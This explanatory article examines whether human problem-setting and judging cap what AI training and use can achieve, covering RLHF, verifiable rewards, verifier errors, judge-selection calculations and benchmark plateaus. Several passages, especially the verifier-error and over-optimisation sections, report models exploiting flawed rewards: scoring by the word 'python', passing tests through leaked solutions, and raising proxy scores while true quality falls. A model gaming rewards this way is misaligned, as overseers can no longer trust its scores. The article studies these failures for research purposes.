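# Trainer-ceiling hypotheses: whether human problem-setting and judgment limit what AI achieves when results cannot be reliably checked

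## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Trainer-ceiling hypotheses hold that human skill at setting problems and judging output limits what people can achieve with artificial intelligence on tasks whose results nobody can reliably check, even as AI systems become more capable. The name is a descriptive label with no established source.

A computer program can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, but no program can do the same for a research proposal. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The release included a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of an argument, and according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) the program accepted the central theorem. That check did not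 depend on any mathematician's opinion of the argument. For research proposals, *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) measured how far experts agreed when scoring the novelty of 98 research ideas from one to ten. Two experts scoring the same idea gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within a point of each other 49.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.236. A lab that wants better proofs from a model can use the program to sort good ones from bad, but for better proposals it has to rely on people like these experts or on a model that learned from them.

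Lean's checker comes close to a *reliable verifier*, meaning a procedure that distinguishes correct results from incorrect ones, or better from worse, with few errors and without relying on the judgment in dispute. If the question is whether reviewers judge proposals well, a review panel's ranking cannot settle it, however clear the panel's procedure is, because the ranking depends on the reviewers' judgment.

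An *open-ended task*, such as writing a proposal, has many acceptable answers, and somebody still has to decide part of what counts as success. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), a paper on training models for such tasks, points out that an output can meet a request in some respects and miss it in others, so a single verdict loses information. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats expert disagreement as a structural feature of creative evaluation, rather than as measurement error around a true score. Two investors who disagree about a product idea may simply want different things from a product, in which case there is no true score that averaging more judgments could recover.

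Two more terms cover what people contribute. *Formulation* is choosing the problem, its framing, its constraints and its criteria of success. *Evaluation* is judging outputs to decide whether to reward them in training or accept them in use. A hospital that asks a model for ways to shorten its waiting list has formulated a problem, and has already ruled out the answer that it should work on a different problem. It evaluates when it chooses which of the model's suggestions to try.

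### From a judgment to a training signal

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning methods differ in where the reward comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers fine-tune the model on examples so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. Then they collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human ratings and can score any new output. In the usual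 form, named after Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write answers like those that scored high.

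The rater never has to write a good answer, or even see one. Lambert notes that the preferred answer need not be correct, since it only had to beat the alternative, and that the method works as well as it does partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. A model can therefore become better at the task than its raters, and the training side of the hypothesis is largely about how far a model can surpass them.

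Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check and gives a reward only when the output passes. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Tülu 3*. For example, when the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it writes out its working, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests.

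A common way to learn from these ones and zeros is to have the model attempt each question several times and compare every attempt with its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula, which apart from a small constant is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. So even with a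 flawless checker, somebody or something has to supply questions of the right difficulty.

### Where people come in

Formulation and evaluation both happen while developers train the model and again when somebody uses it, so people are involved at four points.

Someone has to set the training tasks, which is laborious for RLVR because every task needs a check. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a model that operates computer interfaces, attributes the effort to the need for the instruction, the starting configuration and the reward to agree with one another. Its developers built a system that generates each task along with a small checking program, which must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a finished reference state. A checker can meet both conditions and still fail to test whether the instruction was carried out (it might test that a file exists but ignore its contents), so a further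 stage tests and repairs the checkers. People then design the process that writes the tasks instead of writing the tasks themselves.

People also rate outputs during training, though models now do much of this work. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while a model's judgment costs under a cent. When a model does the rating, human judgment can still enter through its instructions. These are often a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an output. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its criteria are close to a check, such as whether the answer contains exactly five artifacts. Others concern whether the answer shows thoughtful selection, which a grader has to judge by its own idea of thoughtfulness.

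Once a model has been trained, a user gives it a problem. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that people still supply most of the frame in AI-driven discovery, including the criteria of success, and that the novelty of the results is "bounded by the human-supplied framework".

Finally, the user accepts or rejects the AI's output, often before anyone has tried it out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) instead had people carry out 43 research ideas, some from researchers and some from a language model, and then had reviewers score the finished projects. The ideas' average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups on any measure, but the study lacked the statistical power to confirm its hypothesis that the groups differ, so a check of this kind can take months of work and still be inconclusive.

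### How checkable a task is

Verifiability is a matter of degree, because tasks vary considerably in how easily, quickly, accurately and completely anyone can check them. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on Jason Wei's website, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. A sudoku has nearly all of these properties. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and it would take years to test the claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli. People can make a task easier to check by first writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, after which each check takes little effort.

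A result can be hard to check because testing it takes a long time or because no standard for judging it exists yet. Cao and Yang give the example of a drug candidate, which may need years of trials although everyone knows what would count as success. They contrast it with new concepts such as entropy, whose worth became clear only through the theories and technologies that later used them. Money and patience help in testing the drug, but no amount of either could have established the concept's worth when it was new.

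Checkers make mistakes, too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were all equivalent to the correct one. They write a checker's error rates as a single number,

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects)

and if the errors are random, the training signal shrinks by the factor J. Models tolerate a surprising amount of this. In one experiment the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, and the model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. When another group's checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. So "few errors" in the definition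 of a reliable verifier has to cover the kind of error as well as the rate. The same goes, presumably, for human raters: carelessness that falls evenly on good and bad answers should do less harm than a consistent weakness for confident prose.

A check can also cover only part of a task. For the Poincaré result, GeekRadar notes that the Lean proof concerns one counterexample, while the papers go on to claim infinitely many. The papers also prove the main result by two routes, and only one of them had a Lean proof in early December, as Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (The other route uses tools that Morrison helped to develop, and Morrison has posted a plan for formalizing it.) Lean also certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem people had in mind. Gupta and Joshi describe an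 audit that found vacuous and unprovable statements in benchmarks of formal mathematics. Similarly, anyone can check whether a research proposal's references exist and its pilot code runs, but those checks don't establish whether the question deserves three years of somebody's life.

### Two versions, three strengths

The *training version* of the hypothesis concerns how far the tasks people set and the outputs they reward limit what a model learns. The *use version* concerns how far a person's ability to ask for good results and recognise them limits what they get from a finished model. Each version comes in three strengths.

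| Strength | Training version | Use version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | What a model learns varies with the tasks people set and the outputs they reward. | What a person obtains varies with how well that person asks and judges. |
| Slower progress | Without a reliable verifier, more training and larger models bring smaller gains. | Without a reliable verifier, better models improve people's results by less. |
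| Fixed level | A model cannot learn to do better than its trainers can set and reward. | A person cannot obtain better than that person can ask for and recognise. |

The bottom row describes a *supervision ceiling*, a level that results do not pass, however capable the model, as long as the way humans set problems and judge results stays the same. A *capability ceiling* would limit a model or a kind of model no matter who set the problems and judged the results.

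Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, come close to the fixed-level claim about training. They write that relying on human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Their claim allows exceptions and applies only to training on prejudgement, by which they mean a verdict given before anyone has seen the consequences. An expert who marks a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, but Silver and Sutton count a report on the taste from someone who eats the cake as a legitimate signal from the world. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* belongs in the middle row, because it says the ease of training is proportional to how verifiable the task is, without setting a limit.

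The fixed-level claim implies dependence. If human judgment sets the level, then better judgment improves results, at least for models good enough to have reached that level. But dependence does not imply a fixed level. A skilled user might get better results than an unskilled one from every model, by the same margin each time, while both users' results keep improving.

Progress can be slow without hitting a ceiling. Results that improve at a quarter of the speed still reach any given level, but take four times as long. Results could also improve as fast as they do anywhere else and then stop at a ceiling. A slowdown is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling, and steady progress so far is weak evidence against one.

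The middle claim is also hard to test. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a verifier against reinforcement learning with a reward model, on prompts ranging from mathematics to open conversation. The choice barely affected gains in mathematics and code, but gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and training with a verifier levelled off on those tasks whatever the prompts. This counts against the hope that progress on checkable problems will improve performance on other tasks, at least for the small models tested, which answered in a single turn without extended reasoning. It does not establish that progress with a reward model is slow, because that would require comparing a pass rate in mathematics with a judge's scores for conversation, and those scores come from the kind of evaluation whose quality is in question.

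Neither version implies the other. Trainers might cap what a model learns while its users, who ask for less than that, never notice. Or a model might learn a great deal from checkable problems and then meet a user who rejects its best idea. The fixed-level claim about use also requires that people get only what they can recognise. Yet someone who accepts a capable model's first suggestion without understanding it may still get a very good plan. Recognition matters once the person has to choose between suggestions or can reject a good one.

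## How dependence on people differs from a limit on capability

Suppose a laboratory asks each new model for research proposals, and the average score from its reviewers has not changed in two years. The models may have stopped getting better at writing proposals, or the laboratory may have given them too little time and context for their improvement to show. The scores would also stay flat if the laboratory kept posing a question with no outstanding answer, if the reviewers passed over outstanding proposals, or if their scale were too coarse to show the improvement.

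A flat or disappointing result therefore has at least five possible causes: a weak model, poor *elicitation* (drawing out a model's best performance), a poor question, a judge who misses the best output, and a coarse measure. Several can apply at once. Only a weak model is a limit on capability, and people could remove the other four causes without changing the model.

### Plateaus on benchmarks

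Much of the evidence on these causes comes from benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied one part of elicitation, the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model may use on a problem. On FrontierMath, which consists of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual one million tokens to ten million added 11.7 percentage points to the average score of six models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across disciplines, raising it from 64,000 tokens to five million added 11.9 points. The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, evaluators who tested only at the usual limits would have underrated some of these models considerably.

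Larger limits hardly helped elsewhere, adding 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and 0.3 on HealthBench, where a small model grades medical answers against rubrics that physicians wrote. But when the models could submit several answers to the same HealthBench problem, the share of runs that reached a fixed standard at some point rose by 14.2 percentage points. Models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so the small gain in their final scores does not by itself show a limit on their capability.

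Elicitation also matters where no program can check the output. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues used language models to rate conversations in which another model gives emotional support. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than the older GPT-4.1 on knowing when not to give advice, on a scale from 1 to 10. An instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, past GPT-4.1's usual level, so the newer model had not lost the ability. The average over all nine rated qualities fell by just 0.32, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed the drop and how easily an instruction reversed it.

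Poor questions alone can make scores plateau. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, each with tests that a correct solution should pass, and the best score on it rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes that the description left out.

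That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Even a perfect programmer who failed only these would score about 84%, close to where the slowdown began. Some models passed faulty tests because they had seen details of the solutions in training. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lowered scores and leaked solutions raised them, and neither effect had much to do with programming skill.

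### What a judge adds

A judge who misses the best output does a particular and limited kind of damage, which a simple calculation can isolate. Let a model produce n candidates whose quality follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A quality of 0 is average for this model, and 2 is better than about 98% of its output. A judge scores every candidate and picks the one with the highest score. The scores S also follow a standard normal distribution, and they have a correlation r with quality Q. If score and quality are jointly normal, then

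Q = r × S + √(1 − r²) × E

where E, also standard normal, is the part of quality that has no bearing on the judge's score. Choosing the highest S reveals nothing about E, so E averages zero among the picks. The expected quality of the pick is therefore r times the expected highest score. Scores and qualities have the same distribution, so the highest score is on average as high as the highest quality, which gives

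expected quality of the pick = r × expected quality of the best candidate

*Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (Jiang, Lu and Gao, 2026) derives this result and shows that the fraction r does not depend on the number of candidates.

The best of 100 candidates has an expected quality of about 2.51. A weak judge with r = 0.3 gets 0.75 on average, a strong judge with r = 0.9 gets 2.26, and someone who picks at random gets 0.

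If a better model's outputs average 1 instead of 0 and vary as much as before, every result rises by 1, so the weak judge gets 1.75 and the strong judge 3.26. The weak judge still loses as much by choosing badly, but gets the full benefit of the model's improvement. The judge limits how much selection adds to the model's average but doesn't affect the average itself.

Results can thus depend heavily on people even when there is no ceiling. The weak judge with the better model (1.75) does worse than the strong judge with the old model (2.26), so a laboratory with the weak judge and the old model would gain more from a better judge than from a better model. Extra candidates would help least, since the weak judge would get only about 1.46 even with a million candidates from the old model.

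Jiang and colleagues saw something similar with models that generate video. They used 192 scenes from Physics-IQ, which tests whether a generated video follows the physics of the scene. When they raised the number of candidates per scene from 4 to 16, the average score of the best candidate rose from 35.09 to 44.32. The average score of the videos picked by one automatic judge fell from 25.76 to 25.16, and the average for another judge rose only from 27.53 to 27.79. With no selection, the average was 25.07. Someone who saw only the chosen videos would think that the generator could not do better. The formula predicts at least a small gain from the extra candidates, so it overestimates some real judges, such as the first one, whose scores tracked quality less well in the larger pool.

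A judge's ability to pick the best answer depends on how well its scores correlate with the reference scores among answers to the same prompt. The correlation across all prompts can overstate this ability, because a judge can raise it by recognizing which prompts are easy to answer well. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Its picks captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice, somewhat less than the 27% the formula predicts.

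Part of the shortfall probably came from ties produced by the scoring method rather than from poor judgment. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg showed the same judge two answers side by side and asked which was better, it captured 61.2% of the possible gain, compared with 21.1% when it scored the same answers separately. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raise the overall figures, and side-by-side comparison did not help in every test.

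Clearer criteria help only judges that can apply them. Huang and colleagues rewrote their criteria so that a grader could count features of a conversation instead of rating it. Disagreement between strong judges fell by 85%, but the change made little difference to a small model with 7 billion parameters. They conclude that a better rubric can fix the kind of disagreement seen between strong judges, but that only a more capable judge can fix the kind seen with the small model.

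### When better models stop helping

The calculation assumes that a judge can rank the new model's outputs as well as the old model's. But people who can tell a poor proof from a decent one may not be able to tell a very good one from a brilliant one. Suppose a judge ranks candidates perfectly up to a quality of 2, gives everything above that the same top score, and picks at random among ties. The table shows the expected results with 100 candidates as the model improves.

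| Model's average quality | Quality of a perfect judge's pick | Quality of the capped judge's pick | Score the capped judge gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.51 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5.51 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6.51 | 4.06 | 2.00 |

When the model's average rises from 0 to 1, the quality of the capped judge's pick rises by only about 0.2. When the average rises from 3 to 4, it rises by nearly 0.8. By then the judge contributes almost nothing, since a random pick from the last model has an expected quality of 4.00, but the quality of the judge's picks keeps rising. Progress is slower but has no ceiling, and it later speeds up again. The judge's own scores stay flat throughout.

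Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, found flat scores of this kind while choosing a model to summarise documents. A language model graded summaries of 445 legal contracts by eight models. Their average scores for avoiding invented content differed by 0.00225 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then measured what share of the important details about people, organisations and other entities each summary kept, and the averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. This second measure concerns omissions rather than inventions, so the models may really have been equally good at avoiding inventions. Still, the results show that nearly identical top marks can conceal large differences. Fahimi and colleagues leave the question of which summaries readers would prefer for later work.

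Outputs that earn the same score may still contain evidence of which model is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took problems that the leading models of an earlier period had all solved and kept only correct solutions, so scores could not distinguish the models. A language model compared the solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how each model would do on harder problems. The squared error of these predictions was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assigned every model the average capability of earlier ones. The method was less reliable in other periods. In particular, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that judges may have the most trouble recognising progress when it takes an unfamiliar form.

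A true supervision ceiling requires something that holds quality down. A judge who marks down work that is too good to follow would do this, but one who gives all good work the same top mark would not. Suppose weaker candidates look flawed to the judge and stronger ones look wrong, so the judge picks the one whose quality is closest to 2. The quality of the pick then stays within about 0.05 of 2, whether the model's average quality is 0, 2 or 4. Silver and Sutton raise a similar case when they write about strategies that raters undervalue.

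Even this ceiling lasts only while the model produces work at the level the judge prefers. When the model's average quality is 6, nearly every set of 100 candidates lies entirely above 2, so the judge picks the worst candidate, whose expected quality is about 3.5. To keep results at 2, the judge would have to reject every candidate and do the work some other way.

The request can impose a ceiling too. If the best possible answer to a request is worth 2, no model can give a better one until somebody changes the request. Training could also impose a ceiling, because a flawed reward may keep the average value of the model's answers from rising.

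### What would establish a capability ceiling

Failure on a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". So to establish a capability ceiling, evaluators would have to rule out every other cause of the failure and show that results do not improve when the best available people set the problem and judge the output, and when the model has the best tools, ample computing power and the most effective known elicitation methods.

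The measure must also leave room for scores higher than the models have reached. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes *stagnation*, in which the leading models are statistically indistinguishable, from *saturation*, in which they are also close to the highest level observed on the benchmark. Stagnation far below the top is better evidence of a shared limit, provided that higher scores are achievable. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems accounted for much of the gap between 81% and 100%.

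Few evaluations come near this standard, even on computing power alone. McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at the largest limit, 50 million tokens. Results also depend on how evaluators use the computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which smaller models outperformed larger ones on difficult reasoning problems when researchers allocated the computation well. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the procedure used to test them.

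On open-ended tasks, even the best available judges may miss an improvement. If nobody can recognise a better research proposal, scores stay flat under either a supervision ceiling or a capability ceiling. Evaluators could sometimes tell the two apart by having people carry out the proposals, as *The Ideation-Execution Gap* did with research ideas.

Even a convincing demonstration of a limit would apply only to the models tested. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as they used more tokens. A study of only the older two might have correctly reported a ceiling for them, but it would have been wrong to extend that ceiling to their successors.

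Readers often lose that qualification. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published evaluations of language models and estimated that the conclusions in 52.5% of abstracts are about "AI" in general. The models tested in the median paper were 10.45 points behind the best then available on an index of capability. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model from the same company, are 7.9 points apart on that index. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave their test dates, so the 10.45-point figure depends partly on estimated dates.

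### Progress below the pass mark

A measure can also be too coarse at the bottom of its scale. In August 2026 a researcher published results from giving 12 models the same replication task, with three attempts each. The models spanned three years of progress, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. They had to write code to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate, a proposed way for a weak judge to get correct answers from stronger systems.

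In the original experiment, the judge is a small neural network that learns to classify handwritten digits from only six of their pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels of an image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, until the network has six pixels and picks a winner. The players choose their pixels by tree search, which explores many possible continuations of the game. A correct replication has to include both the trained judge and the game. The researcher divided this into 14 requirements and counted how many each attempt met.

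GPT-3's attempt at the digit classifier soon went wrong. GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly but made other mistakes, such as not training it on sparse pixels or having the players move at random. GPT-4 got both the judge and the game wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo often left placeholders for the hardest code. One of o1's three attempts contained an actual tree search and debate procedure. The attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the dishonest player's turns, which made both players work toward the same outcome. Most attempts from GPT-5 onward substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

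Scored only as success or failure, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, and the ability seemed to arrive all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, so progress was measurable about three years before the pass-or-fail result changed. Someone who checked only whether each new model's code was usable would have seen a long plateau and might well have taken it for a ceiling.

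The researcher also concludes that the task would have looked unsuitable for RLVR in 2023 only because models' attempts were so poor. They were so far from correct that a checker could barely have told them apart. The task did not change, but once models produced partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

This is a single task, and the researcher chose it after models had learned to do it. A task on which models had made no progress would not have been used as an example, so this one cannot show how often models improve while still failing. The same person also wrote the requirements and counted how many each attempt met. The original experiment dates from 2018, so newer models may have done better partly because their training data contained more discussion of it.

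The most serious limitation of the exercise for open-ended tasks is that it relied on requirements somebody could write down. Requirements for a research proposal could include a clear question, a feasible budget and a suitable method, but a model might meet all of these without proposing anything worth funding.

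## The case that human judgment limits what models can learn

To train a model to write better research proposals, somebody has to show it good ones or reward it for writing them. The case that human judgment limits what models can learn starts from how much those two methods can teach.

### Copying and rating

Suppose a model learns to imitate one scientist's proposals so well that, for any prompt, it is exactly as likely as the scientist to write each possible proposal. Its proposals are then as good as the scientist's on average, by any measure. If 30% of the scientist's proposals lead to a useful result, so do 30% of the model's. Training would penalise the model for doing better, because leaving out the scientist's weaker ideas would make it predict the scientist's writing less accurately.

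Language models learn from the text of millions of people, so a model that imitated them perfectly would know more than any one of them. But it would still respond to a given prompt with what people tend to write in that situation. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord contrasted this with game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It far surpassed human players because there was an objective way to rate good play.

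Training on ratings loosens the limit, since people can often recognise better work than they can produce. But a model cannot earn a reward for a difference that its raters cannot see. Suppose one proposal would lead to a cure and another to nothing, but raters choose each half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to give them equal scores, so training does not favour proposals like the first. If the useless proposal is better written and 55% of raters prefer it, its score will be about 0.2 points higher, and training will favour proposals like it.

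*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), the essay on the replication exercise with 12 models, reports a common argument among researchers, though its author is more optimistic. They argue that model judges and human preferences cannot replace the test of time, because good research taste takes years to prove itself and even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter.

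Ratings also carry little information. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so 300,000 choices convey at most 37.5 kilobytes. When a model learns to predict text, each token can convey up to about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. However, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, describes a similar problem with tasks that a machine can check, where a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns a single bit. Scarce information slows learning whether it comes from people or machines, but human ratings would impose a fixed limit only if they left something out no matter how many were collected.

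### Supervision as an information channel

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. It treats human supervision as a channel from a *target* to a signal. The target is the correct answer or score, whether or not anyone knows it. The signal is what people provide, such as a label, ranking, demonstration or text. The model receives the task and the signal but never the target. A signal is *sufficient* if it removes all uncertainty about the target. An answer key is sufficient for arithmetic, but a reviewer's score almost certainly isn't sufficient for how worthwhile a proposal will turn out to be.

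The theorem concerns a model's excess error, or how much worse it does on the target than the best model of its kind. Apart from technical conditions, it makes three assumptions:

- All the information about the target that is available in training comes through the human signal.
- Training works perfectly in the long run, so that with enough data the model does as well as possible by the human signal.
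- Every model that does best by the human signal falls short on the target by at least some amount γ, which is greater than zero.

It concludes that in the long run the excess error is at least γ, however large the model and its dataset. The proof takes only a few lines: training leads to a model that does best by the human signal, and every such model falls short by at least γ. The theorem therefore assumes most of its conclusion. The proof doesn't use the assumption that all information comes through people. That assumption matters only because another signal could change what training optimizes for. The theorem leaves open when the best model by the human signal differs from the best model by the target.

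A model can sometimes learn the right answers even when human supervision is insufficient. Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions and give the wrong answer at random 30% of the time. No single label is reliable, but a model that learns the more likely label for each question will always be right. Random errors of this kind mean the model needs more data, but they don't create an error floor. Rodriguez Dominguez nevertheless lists noise as one of three parts of the floor, along with distorted preferences and "semantic compression", the loss of detail when people turn a judgment into words or labels.

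Distorted preferences need not create a floor either, because the bias may happen to favour the best model. Raters who overrate long answers still choose correctly if the longest answer is also the best. This is a counterexample to one of the paper's further theorems, that if the raters' bias varies at all between possible models, the model they favour must be worse than the best one.

The argument is strongest when raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Suppose a model learns from raters to predict whether scientific findings will replicate. The raters judge 800 of 1,000 findings correctly but cannot tell with the other 200, half of which will replicate. If the model has no other signal, it will get about 100 of those 200 wrong whatever it answers, so its error rate cannot fall below about 10%. More labels from the same raters would not help. The minimum would be lower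 if the unclear cases were less evenly split. If 180 of the 200 replicated, a model that always answered yes for them would get only 20 wrong, or 2% of the total, but it would need some way to learn that yes was the better guess.

The condition that the model has no other signal is hard to meet, even in this example. The model might learn from the 800 clear cases that findings from small samples tend to fail, and apply that to the 200 unclear ones. Rodriguez Dominguez proves only that the error occurs in some world consistent with the labels, not necessarily the actual one. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, test how far models can extrapolate this way.

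The paper's own experiments add little evidence. In one, three small language models trained on 1,000 human comparisons predicted which of two answers people preferred. They were right 39.9–44.1% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding a second signal from another language model raised the range only to 44.0–46.5%. All three models were more accurate with 16,000 comparisons than with 2,000, so the results do not show a level of error that more comparisons cannot reduce.

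In another experiment, a reward model compared two solutions to each school mathematics problem and picked the correct one 69.6% of the time. Checking against the answer key succeeded every time, as it must, but the reward model's errors could have come from its size or training data as easily as from any limit on what people can judge.

### Signals that do not come from raters

Rodriguez Dominguez says that other signals can lower the floor, and that a sufficient signal removes it. Ratings from another model can average out noise, according to the paper, but add no fundamentally new information about the target. Running a program, retrieving a document or using a tool can add new information, which lowers the floor. In the replication example, a quick experiment that settled half of the 200 unclear cases would reduce the floor from 10% to 5%.

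Developers already use such signals extensively. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides the training that follows text prediction into three kinds, in which a model learns form from demonstrations, taste from a learned judge, and judgment from program checks such as unit tests. Human supervision therefore doesn't dominate what models learn about mathematics or programming, but it comes closer to doing so for research proposals, which a program can check only in part.

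Even for proposals, human supervision in the paper's sense is much broader than trainers' judgment, because it includes all the text that people have selected for training. A model can learn what happened to the patients in a clinical trial from a table of results, and the table is just as useful if the person who typed it in could not tell a good trial from a bad one. A model could therefore learn things about the world that its trainers would have misjudged, even if everything it knows came from text written by people.

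### When training pushes a reward too far

When raters have a blind spot, the model gets no useful training signal there. A flawed reward model can do more damage, because training pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs, including those that score high only by mistake. At first, scores and true quality rise together. With enough training, true quality starts to fall while scores keep rising, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

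Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and used the gold model to measure the answers' true quality.

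They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. When the smaller reward model picked the best of n answers, the gain in true quality followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

and when reinforcement learning changed the model itself, it followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

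where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. In the formula for the best of n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance.

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of about six answers brings a gain of 0.8. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls back to 0.8 by about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

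Only certain kinds of error can cause this decline. If a reward model's score were true quality plus bell-shaped noise, as in the earlier calculation about judges, more selection would bring smaller gains than expected but would never lower quality. Gao and colleagues infer that their reward models had other kinds of error. Rewards that a program calculates can have such errors too. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

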